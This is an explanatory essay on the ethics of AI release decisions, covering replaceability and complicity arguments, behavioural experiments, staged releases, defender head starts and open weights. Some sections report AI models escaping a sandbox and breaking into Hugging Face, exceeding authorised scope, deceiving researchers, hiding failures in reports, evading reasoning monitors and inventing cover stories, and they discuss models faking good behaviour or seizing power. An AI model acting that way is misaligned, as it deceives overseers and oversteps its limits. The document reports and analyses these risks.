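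Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others from doing. In his view, George would have no integrity left if he had to give up his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans made that the best option. But Williams thought such convictions could sometimes be outweighed. In another of his cases, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

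George's case only partly applies to companies. A company has less claim than a person to deep convictions, although its engineers may be in exactly George's position. On the other hand, George has a better excuse than most developers. He would slow the research down by doing it half-heartedly, whereas a developer that releases a model to beat a rival usually works as fast as it can.

Jonathan Glover (1975) was more sympathetic to reasoning from consequences. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he accepted that when someone else really would do the same thing instead, there is little to object to on those grounds, but he thought people claim this far too easily. They overlook side effects, such as the way one person's participation encourages others, and they treat very small harms as if they were nothing.

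Glover illustrated the mistake about small harms by imagining a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can now say that he did nobody any noticeable harm. Glover answered that a hundredth of a noticeable harm counts as a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody can perceive it. The same applies if twenty developers each cut a week from their testing and each says that one week is too little to matter.

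Derek Parfit took up the harder case in which each person's act really makes no difference to the outcome. In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made the outcome worse. Since it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limited the group responsible for those acts to the smallest number of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which includes both gunmen but no bystanders.

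Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day, each knowing that the other will. Each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. On Parfit's view they harm people together, and each acts wrongly if it knew enough to see this. The argument is less help if one developer releases a model and the other then abandons its project, because there is no group to blame. But few people would acquit an assassin because a second one was waiting nearby, since the first still killed the victim, even if the victim was in danger anyway.

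The replaceability argument is therefore weaker than its users want. A duty not to endanger people applies to each developer's own acts, so it still holds when a rival is willing to do the same thing. For someone who judges by results, a rival does reduce the harm that a release adds, but only by the amount the rival would actually have caused otherwise.

### How much a replaceable contribution counts

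A developer seldom carries out an attack itself. More often it supplies a tool that somebody else misuses, which raises the question of complicity, or knowingly contributing to another person's wrongdoing. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin judge a contribution by how bad the main wrong was, how responsible the contributor was for helping (which depends partly on what it knew and how freely it acted), and how much the help mattered. They multiply these factors, so the blame is zero if any factor is zero, and then add some blame if the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

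Replaceability affects only how much the help mattered. Lepora and Goodin require only that the wrong could have happened in a way that depended on the help, not that the help was indispensable. If an attacker uses one developer's model when three others would have served, that developer has still contributed, though less than if it had been the only possible supplier. The developer's blame also depends on factors unrelated to rivals, such as whether it knew about the danger and whether it can still withdraw the help, which it can do by suspending an account but not after releasing open weights.

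Lepora and Goodin also distinguish being complicit from acting wrongly overall. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers' militias controlled, and the militias took some of the food. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps that November, while other sections stayed into 1995. Those that stayed could argue that they saved enough lives to justify helping the militias, but not deny that they were helping them. Similarly, a developer may be right to release a dual-use model for good reasons and still owe something to the people its model helps injure, such as monitoring, repairs or compensation.

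### Responsibility for rivals who follow

When a developer's release leads rivals to release too, the developer can argue that the rivals made their own choice. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined how lawyers treat cases where one person's choice follows another's. If someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, we usually regard the later choice as the cause of the harm. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife doesn't cause a stabbing that the buyer commits with it. On this view, a developer isn't responsible when a rival decides to copy its model or rush a release as it did.

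The rule has exceptions that fit AI developers rather well. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. An English court made the decorator pay, although the thief had acted freely, because the duty to lock the door existed to keep thieves out. Similarly, a developer with poor security can hardly blame the theft of its model's weights entirely on the thief. When a rival uses fraudulent accounts to distil a developer's model, the case against the developer is weaker if the developer made a reasonable effort to stop them.

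*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is closer to a race. A Los Angeles radio station with many teenage listeners offered cash to the first person to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to follow him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The station argued that it was not responsible for the teenagers' driving. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to its contest. The teenage driver remained liable too.

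Two parties can therefore be fully responsible for the same harm. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so holding a leader responsible for starting a rush doesn't make its followers less responsible for what they did. But foreseeability alone isn't enough to establish responsibility. A company that publishes a cure isn't responsible for a bad copy just because it could foresee that somebody would make one. A leader is more responsible when it does something it had reason to avoid even if nobody copied it, such as cutting its tests short, and when it knows that this puts strong pressure on others. It is less responsible when rivals had easy alternatives or would have hurried regardless.

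A developer cannot consistently use its rivals' expected conduct to excuse a release, and then deny responsibility for their conduct when its release makes them hurry. Someone who judges only by results should count both effects. The harm that a rival would have done anyway reduces the difference a release makes, and any harm that the release causes through rivals increases it. Someone who thinks that developers aren't responsible for what others freely choose to do should count neither. On that view, a developer that holds back isn't responsible for what its rival does next, so the rival's plans don't excuse it for acting first.

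### "Better us than them"

Frontier developers usually go further than the replaceability argument and say that their presence makes things better, because somebody less careful would otherwise be in the lead. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in litigation, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic similarly calls its work a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

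In its strongest form, the argument holds that a careful company can do good without winning outright. Some safety research needs access to the most capable models, because weaker ones do not show the same problems. A leading company can also show that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to call it impossible. Legislators are also more likely to listen to a company that would have to obey the rule it proposes. If these effects are large, staying out would be a mistake even for people who wish nobody were building such systems. A careful developer might slow down a whole industry, as George might slow down the weapons laboratory.

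The main objection is that every entrant speeds up the race. It raises money, trains researchers who may leave for other companies, shows customers what is possible and gives existing developers another rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that the current leader has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance if it took the lead. If the newcomer has a 40% chance of taking the lead, its entry reduces the risk by 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points. But if the extra competition also makes whichever company leads hurry, and this adds more than 4 points to the risk, entry does more harm than good. In general, entry helps only if *s* < *q*(*R* − *C*), where *s* is the risk added by haste, *q* is the newcomer's chance of taking the lead, and *R* and *C* are the risks with the current leader and the newcomer in the lead.

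A newcomer that only compares 10% with 20% leaves out both *q* and *s*. It also relies on its own estimate of how careful it will be. If its true figure is 18%, because it will face the same commercial pressure as everyone else, the benefit falls to 0.8 points. The formula assumes that whoever leads decides the outcome. If the careless company reaches the same capability a year later and can still cause the disaster, the newcomer has to use that year to build lasting protections, such as defences or regulation.

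Several companies can make the same argument in turn. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each new company added to the competition, but only one can lead at any time, so the harm from haste grows faster than the benefit from care. This does not prove that any of them was wrong, because the others might have raced just as hard with one rival fewer, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic or OpenAI.

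A company's argument that its presence improves on the alternative is more credible if the company says in advance what would prove it wrong, for example by following William Saunders's advice to write down when it would stop racing. A company that has never given up revenue for safety and has opposed rules that would bind its rivals has little evidence for the argument. Even a company with a good record still has to answer objections from the people it endangers. Someone at risk from two developers can reasonably object to both, even if one is worse.

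### Experiments on the replacement excuse

The replaceability argument measurably affects how people behave, whether or not it is sound. Falk and colleagues offered each of 124 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to have a healthy young mouse killed, and 46.0% accepted. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Anyone who chose the killing received €10, and one person's choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups 58.6% accepted, and every mouse in every group died. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, so each participant who refused when deciding alone saved one. The researchers told participants this only afterwards.

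The effect came from people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter. Let the value of €10 be 1, let *c* be the moral cost that a person attaches to the deaths, and let *p* be the chance that everyone else in the group refuses. Somebody who accepts gets 1 − *c*. Somebody who refuses expects a moral cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because the mice die anyway if anyone else accepts. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing when *c* ≤ 1/*p*. A person who decides alone (*p* = 1) takes the money only if the moral cost is no more than 1, but at *p* = 10% the same person will accept a moral cost of up to 10. The belief that refusing is pointless can also be partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect others to accept become more willing to accept themselves, which makes any one refusal less likely to save the mice.

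But 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would not matter still refused the money, perhaps for reasons like George's.

Falk and colleagues then ran a version with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated. When they decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the group's €120 donation, 58.3% kept it. Participants then played a second round they had not been told about. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among most of those who decided alone, so the experience of being replaceable made people more selfish.

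In another 30 groups, people decided one after another and could see what had happened so far. About a third of them took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once somebody had destroyed it. Overall, 72.1% took the money in the first round. Among those who went first, 43.3% took it, about the same share as among people who decided alone. Half of the first movers tried to save the donation and then learned that others had destroyed it, and in the second round 76.7% of first movers took the money. The nearest parallel in AI is a developer that sees a rival release open weights and concludes that nothing is left to protect. That conclusion was correct in the experiment, because the rules made the loss total and permanent, but a second dangerous AI model can still add to the harm done by the first.

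Researchers disagree about how far social norms can limit the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to be selfish where no norm existed. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

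Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm against harmful trades did not stop many people from attempting them. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The least profitable trades left buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. When each trader could make only one trade, 16% attempted trades with such tiny gains, and when each could make three, 32% did. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that all of them were replaceable, 83% did. People judged trading about equally inappropriate in all these markets, so these traders were breaking a norm they knew. In a further test, the researchers led some traders to believe that many others were active, and those traders became more active.

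Blaming markets as such would be too simple. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reran a well-known mouse experiment from 2013 and concluded that repeated play had caused the moral decline originally attributed to markets. To account for this, Ziegler and colleagues had people who decided alone repeat their choices as often as the traders did, and still found a much larger effect among replaceable traders.

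The way a choice is described can change what people choose. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,414 Germans about choices such as whether to take a cheap flight or a cleaner but more expensive train, with real money and real carbon reductions at stake for some of them. People chose the more polluting option more often when told that someone else might take the seat, especially for travel and clothing. Telling them that the seat might stay empty had an even stronger effect. These results are preliminary, but developers will recognise the second excuse too, since a finished model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars looks wasted if nobody may use it. Both excuses leave out later effects. Airlines schedule fewer flights if enough people stop buying tickets, and investors may finance fewer dangerous models if developers stop selling them.

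People sometimes seek out the excuse that their own decision made little difference. In an earlier paper with the same title as the mouse study, Falk and Szech (2016) let participants make their own decision less likely to determine the outcome, and Ziegler and colleagues report that almost a third paid to do so.

These experiments apply only partly to companies. The participants were mostly students who made anonymous choices about small sums, could not talk to one another and had no reputation to protect. A frontier developer has a handful of known rivals. It can negotiate with them, ask for regulation, or announce what it will do and let others respond. Because its conduct is visible, it also has more reason to follow a norm than an anonymous trader does. Other differences make it more tempting for a developer to excuse itself by saying that someone else would act anyway. A launch can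 be worth billions, and hundreds of staff share the decision, so each of them can see themselves as replaceable, as the company sees itself. Participants in the experiments were replaceable by design, whereas a developer has to estimate how replaceable it is and profits from a high estimate. The experiments give good reason to distrust a company's belief that its restraint would be pointless, even if the belief is sincere, but they can't show whether it is true in a given case.

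### A twelve-month example

As an example with invented figures, suppose that a developer has a model without effective safeguards, and that people suffer 10 units of harm each month that at least one such model is available. A second model adds no harm, because attackers need only one. A rival will have a similar model ready in four months, or in three if the developer announces what it has achieved.

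| The developer's choice | Months with an unguarded model available | Harm over 12 months | Extra harm compared with silent withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 12 | 120 | 40 |
| Withhold silently | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| Withhold but announce | 9 | 90 | 10 |

Release adds 40 units, because 80 of the 120 would have come anyway. The developer would therefore be wrong to say that release makes no difference, and its critics would be wrong to say that it adds 120. The announcement adds 10, even if the developer never gives anyone access, because it brings the rival's release forward by a month. A developer that uses the rival to reduce its responsibility from 120 to 40 must also accept responsibility for these 10. If it thinks that the rival's free choice clears it of the 10, it cannot subtract the 80 either, and is responsible for whatever people do with its own model all year.

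The estimate of 80 assumes that the rival succeeds. If there is a 30% chance that the rival produces nothing within the year, silent withholding has an expected harm of 0.7 × 80 = 56, and immediate release adds 64. Parfit's problem appears if a second developer also has such a model ready today. If each expects the other to release, each calculates that its own release adds no harm. If both withheld, the rival's model would still arrive after four months and the harm would be 80, so by releasing they together add 40 units that neither attributes to itself.

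Developers tend to forget that a rival that would supply the harm anyway would also supply much of the benefit. Suppose that people gain 6 units each month the model is available from anyone. A developer might credit its release with 12 × 6 = 72 units of benefit and subtract only the 40 units of extra harm, for a gain of 32. But the rival would have provided 48 of those 72 units. The extra benefit is therefore 24 and the extra harm is 40, so the release leaves people 16 units worse off. With no rival, it would leave them 48 units worse off. If the rival replaces harm and benefit equally, it reduces the net harm of a bad release but cannot turn it into a net benefit.

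The rival's model changes the verdict only if it would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. This is plausible because one unguarded model may be enough for attackers, while patients and businesses also care about price, language and reliability. Suppose the rival's model causes all of the harm but provides only 3 units of benefit a month.

| The developer's choice | Benefit | Harm | Total |
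|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 72 | 120 | −48 |
| Never release | 24 | 80 | −56 |
| Release once the rival has | 48 | 80 | −32 |

Immediate release is now better than never releasing, as the replaceability argument would suggest. But waiting until the rival has released its model is better still, because only then is the developer's contribution to the harm redundant. The developer may lose customers by waiting, but that loss counts only to the extent that it affects other people, for example by reducing the money available for safety research. If every developer waited for another to release an unguarded model first, none would release one.

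## Deciding whether, when and to whom to release a model

A developer may time its release by waiting for a rival to go first, but it still has to decide who may use the model in the meantime. Its options differ most in how easily it can reverse them. It can close a customer's account in seconds, but it can't get the model back once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Five options, from most to least reversible

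Letting only the company's own staff use the model is the easiest choice to reverse. Outsiders cannot misuse the model, and rivals cannot collect its answers for distillation, though rivals can still hire away staff, steal the weights or learn from published results that a capability exists. The public gets none of the direct benefits, and the company cannot sell access to it. A model used only internally can also still harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Switching such a model off does not undo a break-in or remove the code the model has written for its successors.

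The developer can instead give early access to selected defenders, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems, so that they can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Everyone outside the group has to wait, including small companies with equally weak software, and someone has to choose the members. Each new partner also adds a way for access to leak. Some partners may be rivals, who will see what the model can do. The repairs can also help attackers, who can compare a program's old and new versions to locate the flaw.

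Restricted public access lets many more people use a model but limits what they can do with it, through filters, identity checks or caps on use. OpenAI chose this approach for GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it calls critical cyber capability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company launched it on September 3, 2026 to customers in its Daybreak program, with wider availability to follow. Restrictions keep the most dangerous skills from most users, but they also block honest security researchers whose questions look like an attacker's. A rival can copy any skill the filters let through, and can use fake accounts to get past the identity checks.

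With general access, anybody who pays can use the model under ordinary rules. More people benefit, and more outsiders find its faults. The developer keeps some control because the model still runs on computers it manages. It can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. But rivals can collect millions of the model's answers, and withdrawing the model does not delete those answers. Withdrawal also hurts businesses that have built products on the model.

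Open weights let people run the model on their own machines without asking anyone. Nobody can later take it away, raise the price or read their questions. A rival gets the finished model and can train it further, though it usually does not get the original data or training code. A developer that restricts access can still release the weights later, but it cannot recall them once released, so it has good reason to start with restrictions when it is unsure.

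### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released weights only for the smallest version, which had 124 million. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model on November 5. Meanwhile, it watched for misuse and worked with university groups that studied how convincing the text was and how to detect it.

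Critics objected immediately. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Critics also complained that secrecy mainly hurt academics, since a government that wanted to generate propaganda could afford to train its own model.

Even a student could afford to try copying GPT-2. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size, using computing time that Google gave to researchers for free, and would soon publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. In an essay called "The Hacker Learns to Trust", he explained that he still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, but that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and by then developers would need a habit of respecting each other's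 requests for time. He argued that if a student undid a company's caution within months, other companies would conclude that caution was pointless. His model also proved much weaker than OpenAI's, so he was withholding less than he had first thought.

On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was withholding. They estimated that the computing time would cost about $50,000. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI withheld the original for another 75 days, although anyone could already download a model of that size.

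In its final report on the release, in November, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it could not last, because OpenAI had published enough for two students to reproduce the model within about six months. Leahy's choice shows that competitors can copy restraint as well as technology, but his restraint could not delay public access for long, because only one other team had to disagree and release its own version.

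### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director during the GPT-2 episode, made a similar decision seven years later as head of Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would not yet release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said that Mythos had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike, so that they could repair their software.

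Mint advised some scepticism, since Anthropic had built and tested the model itself and stood to gain if people thought it was extraordinary. But it took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a competitor, had joined. Later evidence supports that judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the delay to find and fix 271 flaws with Mythos, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

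Anthropic also had commercial reasons to like this arrangement. It promised to cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs, but planned to charge them five times the price of Opus after that. Large software makers would get used to its most expensive product while their competitors waited for access. The security reasons may still have been sincere, and someone who weighs only consequences would not much care whether they were. But a company that sells both a general-purpose model and the early access needed to defend against such models earns more when the threat looks worse, which is an awkward incentive. The United States government had its own reason to dislike the program, because it keeps some software flaws secret to use against adversaries, and Glasswing's members might fix them.

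In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 more widely, with extra safeguards, but not the Mythos models themselves. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from around that time, the US government used export controls to delay Fable's deployment. The essay also dates Anthropic staff's first use of Mythos, in its first version, to February 24, six weeks before the company announced Glasswing.

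### Why defenders need a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between a developer, an attacker and a defender to work out when a program like Glasswing is worthwhile. The developer first commits to a release plan. It can give a new model to the attacker and the defender at the same time, give it to the defender *W* weeks early, or withhold it from both, leaving them with the previous model. The attacker and the defender then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

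The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair (a patch), test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work backwards from the patch once it is out, and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The chance that each attempt succeeds depends on which AI model the player has. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage every week in proportion to the share of computers that still lack the patch.

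The developer chooses the plan with the highest value of *u* − *cW*, where *u* is the defender's result, *W* is the number of weeks of delay, and *c* is the developer's loss from each week. The defender's result gets worse with damage and with the defender's own effort. Landolt and colleagues find the best plan by solving the contest backwards from its last week for every possible *W*.

When attackers and defenders have the same model, attackers tend to have the advantage because they have fewer steps to complete. A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With the rates estimated for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to ship a patch, and then users still have to install it. An attacker with only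 Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so on average a defender with Mythos Preview ships the patch first.

For GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024, the same calculation shows the defender finishing first, in 35 weeks against the attacker's 39. The attacker finishes first with later models because the models' estimated skill at writing exploits grew faster than their skill at writing and testing patches. Even when the defender releases a patch first, slow installation leaves computers exposed.

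In the simulation, when the attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender was hardly better off. Giving Mythos to the defender alone, while the attacker stayed with Opus 4.6, reduced the defender's losses by 28% compared with equal access.

Landolt and colleagues then tested whether the developer's best choice depended on the exact success rates. For each of four steps from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of rates and solved the game again with a single flaw. Giving the defender early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest figure for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. For that step, the best head start was typically 12 weeks, compared with 24 weeks in the game with two flaws and the central estimates.

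These percentages are less certain than they look. The success rates come from the language model GPT-5.1, which played five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and turned benchmark scores into guesses about weekly success. The differences between the five sets of guesses determined how widely the random draws varied. Those differences are likely to understate the real uncertainty, because the simulated experts probably share the same blind spots. Landolt and colleagues also had to choose the cost of delay themselves, since no public data exist.

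The rates vary between draws, but every draw makes the same assumptions: the attacker cannot get early access, the defender can see the attacker's progress, and the developer cares about the defender's losses as well as its own. The 95% is therefore not the probability that Glasswing was the right decision. The argument for some head start is more convincing than the figure of 168 days, because that argument depends mainly on defence having more steps than attack.

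### When a rival may release first

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* models this competition, assuming that firms can improve their products by working on them longer but gain an advantage by releasing first. Suppose two firms both plan to launch in June. One can move to May and have the market to itself for a month, though with a slightly worse product. The other then has a reason to choose April. They keep moving their launches earlier until the product would be so poor that the advantage of being first no longer makes up for it. An early release also harms outsiders, and the firms bear only part of that harm, so they release earlier than would be best for society.

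In this model, a compulsory waiting period makes products worse, because firms then race to announce and a product's quality is already fixed when the waiting begins. A minimum quality standard works better and can produce the best outcome for society, while a tax on the harm corrects only part of the problem. A delay like Glasswing's differs from this waiting period because other people use the time to repair their software, even if the developer leaves its model unchanged.

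How much a developer can achieve by delaying a model's public release depends on when a rival releases an equally capable one. Suppose defenders get the model on day 0 and need 110 days to find the important flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Attackers can use whichever model becomes public first, the developer's or the rival's, so defenders are exposed from that release until day 110.

| Developer's public release | Exposed days if the rival releases on day 120 | Exposed days if the rival releases on day 80 |
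|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Day 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Day 110 | 0 | 30 |
| Never | 0 | 30 |

If the rival arrives on day 120, the developer can launch on day 110, ten days earlier, and leave no exposed days. If the rival arrives on day 80, there will be at least 30 exposed days whatever the developer does. Waiting until day 80 still prevents 80 of the 110 exposed days that would follow from launching on day 0, but waiting longer doesn't prevent any more.

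A developer seldom knows when a rival will release its model. Suppose the rival is equally likely to release on day 80 or day 120. Releasing on day 80 leaves 30 exposed days, while waiting until day 110 leaves 15 on average. The developer can keep that benefit and lose fewer customers by releasing on day 110 or just after the rival, whichever comes first. This makes sense only if the rival's model is as useful to attackers as the developer's. If the rival's model is weaker or has good filters, following it immediately would create the danger the developer was trying to avoid.

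The developer can also help defenders finish sooner by paying for engineers, having them repair hospitals and power grids first, or giving defenders access earlier. If it had used the model internally for six weeks before giving defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, they would finish on day 152, leaving systems exposed for 32 days even with the slower rival. Early internal testing may be necessary, but it takes time that defenders could have used.

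### GPT-6.1 Astra

Giving defenders a head start does not help much when the danger is the model's own conduct. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, but in late September it announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a harsher account from The Wall Street Journal, in which the model disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

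According to CBS News, Jain described a trade-off in making models more persistent. Users want a model to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" in this respect than earlier models. But the obstacle may be that the model lacks permission, so a more persistent model is also more likely to do something that nobody allowed.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. On November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI went seven weeks without a better product while it was competing hard for business customers, which is some evidence that safety tests can change its plans. Its sacrifice was limited because it could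 still sell GPT-6 Astra.

It is less clear whether the delay solved the problem. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which seems very similar to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The comparisons he quotes are with GPT-6, so they do not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

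OpenAI tightened some parts of the release by strengthening its protections against distillation and planning to let only a small, separately approved group use a version that refuses fewer cyber requests. These restrictions limit what attackers and rivals can get from the model, but they do less for an ordinary customer whose assistant hides that part of a job failed.

### The case against delay

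The benefits lost through delay are easy to underrate because nobody can identify the patients a withheld model would have helped. Defenders who are not among the chosen partners also lose out. A small software company outside Glasswing had to protect its customers without Mythos while larger companies repaired their own products.

Delaying a model's release also keeps people ignorant of how capable AI has become. Most people, including many legislators, judge AI by the products they can try. If the best models are far ahead of those products, the public will prepare for a weaker technology than already exists. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving access to selected researchers and companies does little to prevent this, because it does not make society as a whole aware of what AI can do.

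The main risk the essay describes arises inside the companies. Suppose a company delays each public release for safety tests but immediately uses the new model to help build the next one. If a model has goals that nobody intended, or secretly serves a few people at the top, it may pass those goals or that loyalty on to its successors before the public has used any of them. Eventually, the company tests a model that could seize power. By then the model may be able to fake good behaviour or escape, and competition will push the company to release it anyway. Testing before public release would be too late because the dangerous step was letting an earlier model do the research.

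The essay therefore recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It suggests that companies publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research. This would reverse the usual order, in which staff get a model first.

The essay's argument is weakest on misuse. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that keeping public models well behind the frontier might even be the best way to protect defenders. It still argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But a wave of attacks on hospitals would be terrible without being a global catastrophe. The essay also concedes that release helps rivals, who can distil the model or use it for their own research, and calls this plausibly the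 biggest drawback. That concern is more pressing with GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model that OpenAI has both rated High for AI self-improvement and released to outsiders.

The gap between internal and public models may be about to grow. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some concealed their reasoning or made up a cover story for it. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

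Her sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But neither company contradicted the main point in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

If these employees are right, internal use could be dangerous for the same reason as release, which is that the developer cannot control the model. Keeping the model in-house means fewer people can misuse it, but does not correct its goals. It also leaves the most powerful technology with a few executives, and some employees told Mills they feared those executives would put profit before safety.

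Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies would offer limited access to their models through products for business, science and mathematics. That would spread some of the benefits and make misuse harder. But it would not show the public everything the models can do, and the company would still be using an uncontrolled model itself. Stopping or slowing training makes more sense as a response to that danger than changing which customers get access.

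### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights object to leaving any company in charge of access. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can examine the model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Users can keep working even if a company does not serve their country or a government cuts it off with export controls. Open weights also let new companies compete without first paying for expensive training, which reduces the power of the few that can afford it.

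They also point out that critics often count all the harm an open model might do instead of its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline such as existing models and search engines. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most did not make this comparison properly. If a would-be criminal could get the same information from a library, withholding the model's weights prevents little harm and loses all these benefits.

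The argument is weaker for models at the frontier, because nothing in the baseline is as capable. Mint also worried that open-source developers, particularly in China, pay less attention to safety. A careful developer can test its model before publishing the weights, but anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so its tests have to cover what the model can do as well as what it refuses.

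Irreversibility matters more the longer the harm would last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model provides 10 units of benefit a month through the company's own servers and 14 a month with open weights. There is a probability *p* that people can use it to do 60 units of harm a month. This would become clear after one month, and the company would then withdraw the model if it still controlled it. Over two years, the controlled model is worth 240(1 − *p*) − 50*p* on average, and the open one 336 − 1,440*p*. Open weights are better only if *p* is below about 8%.

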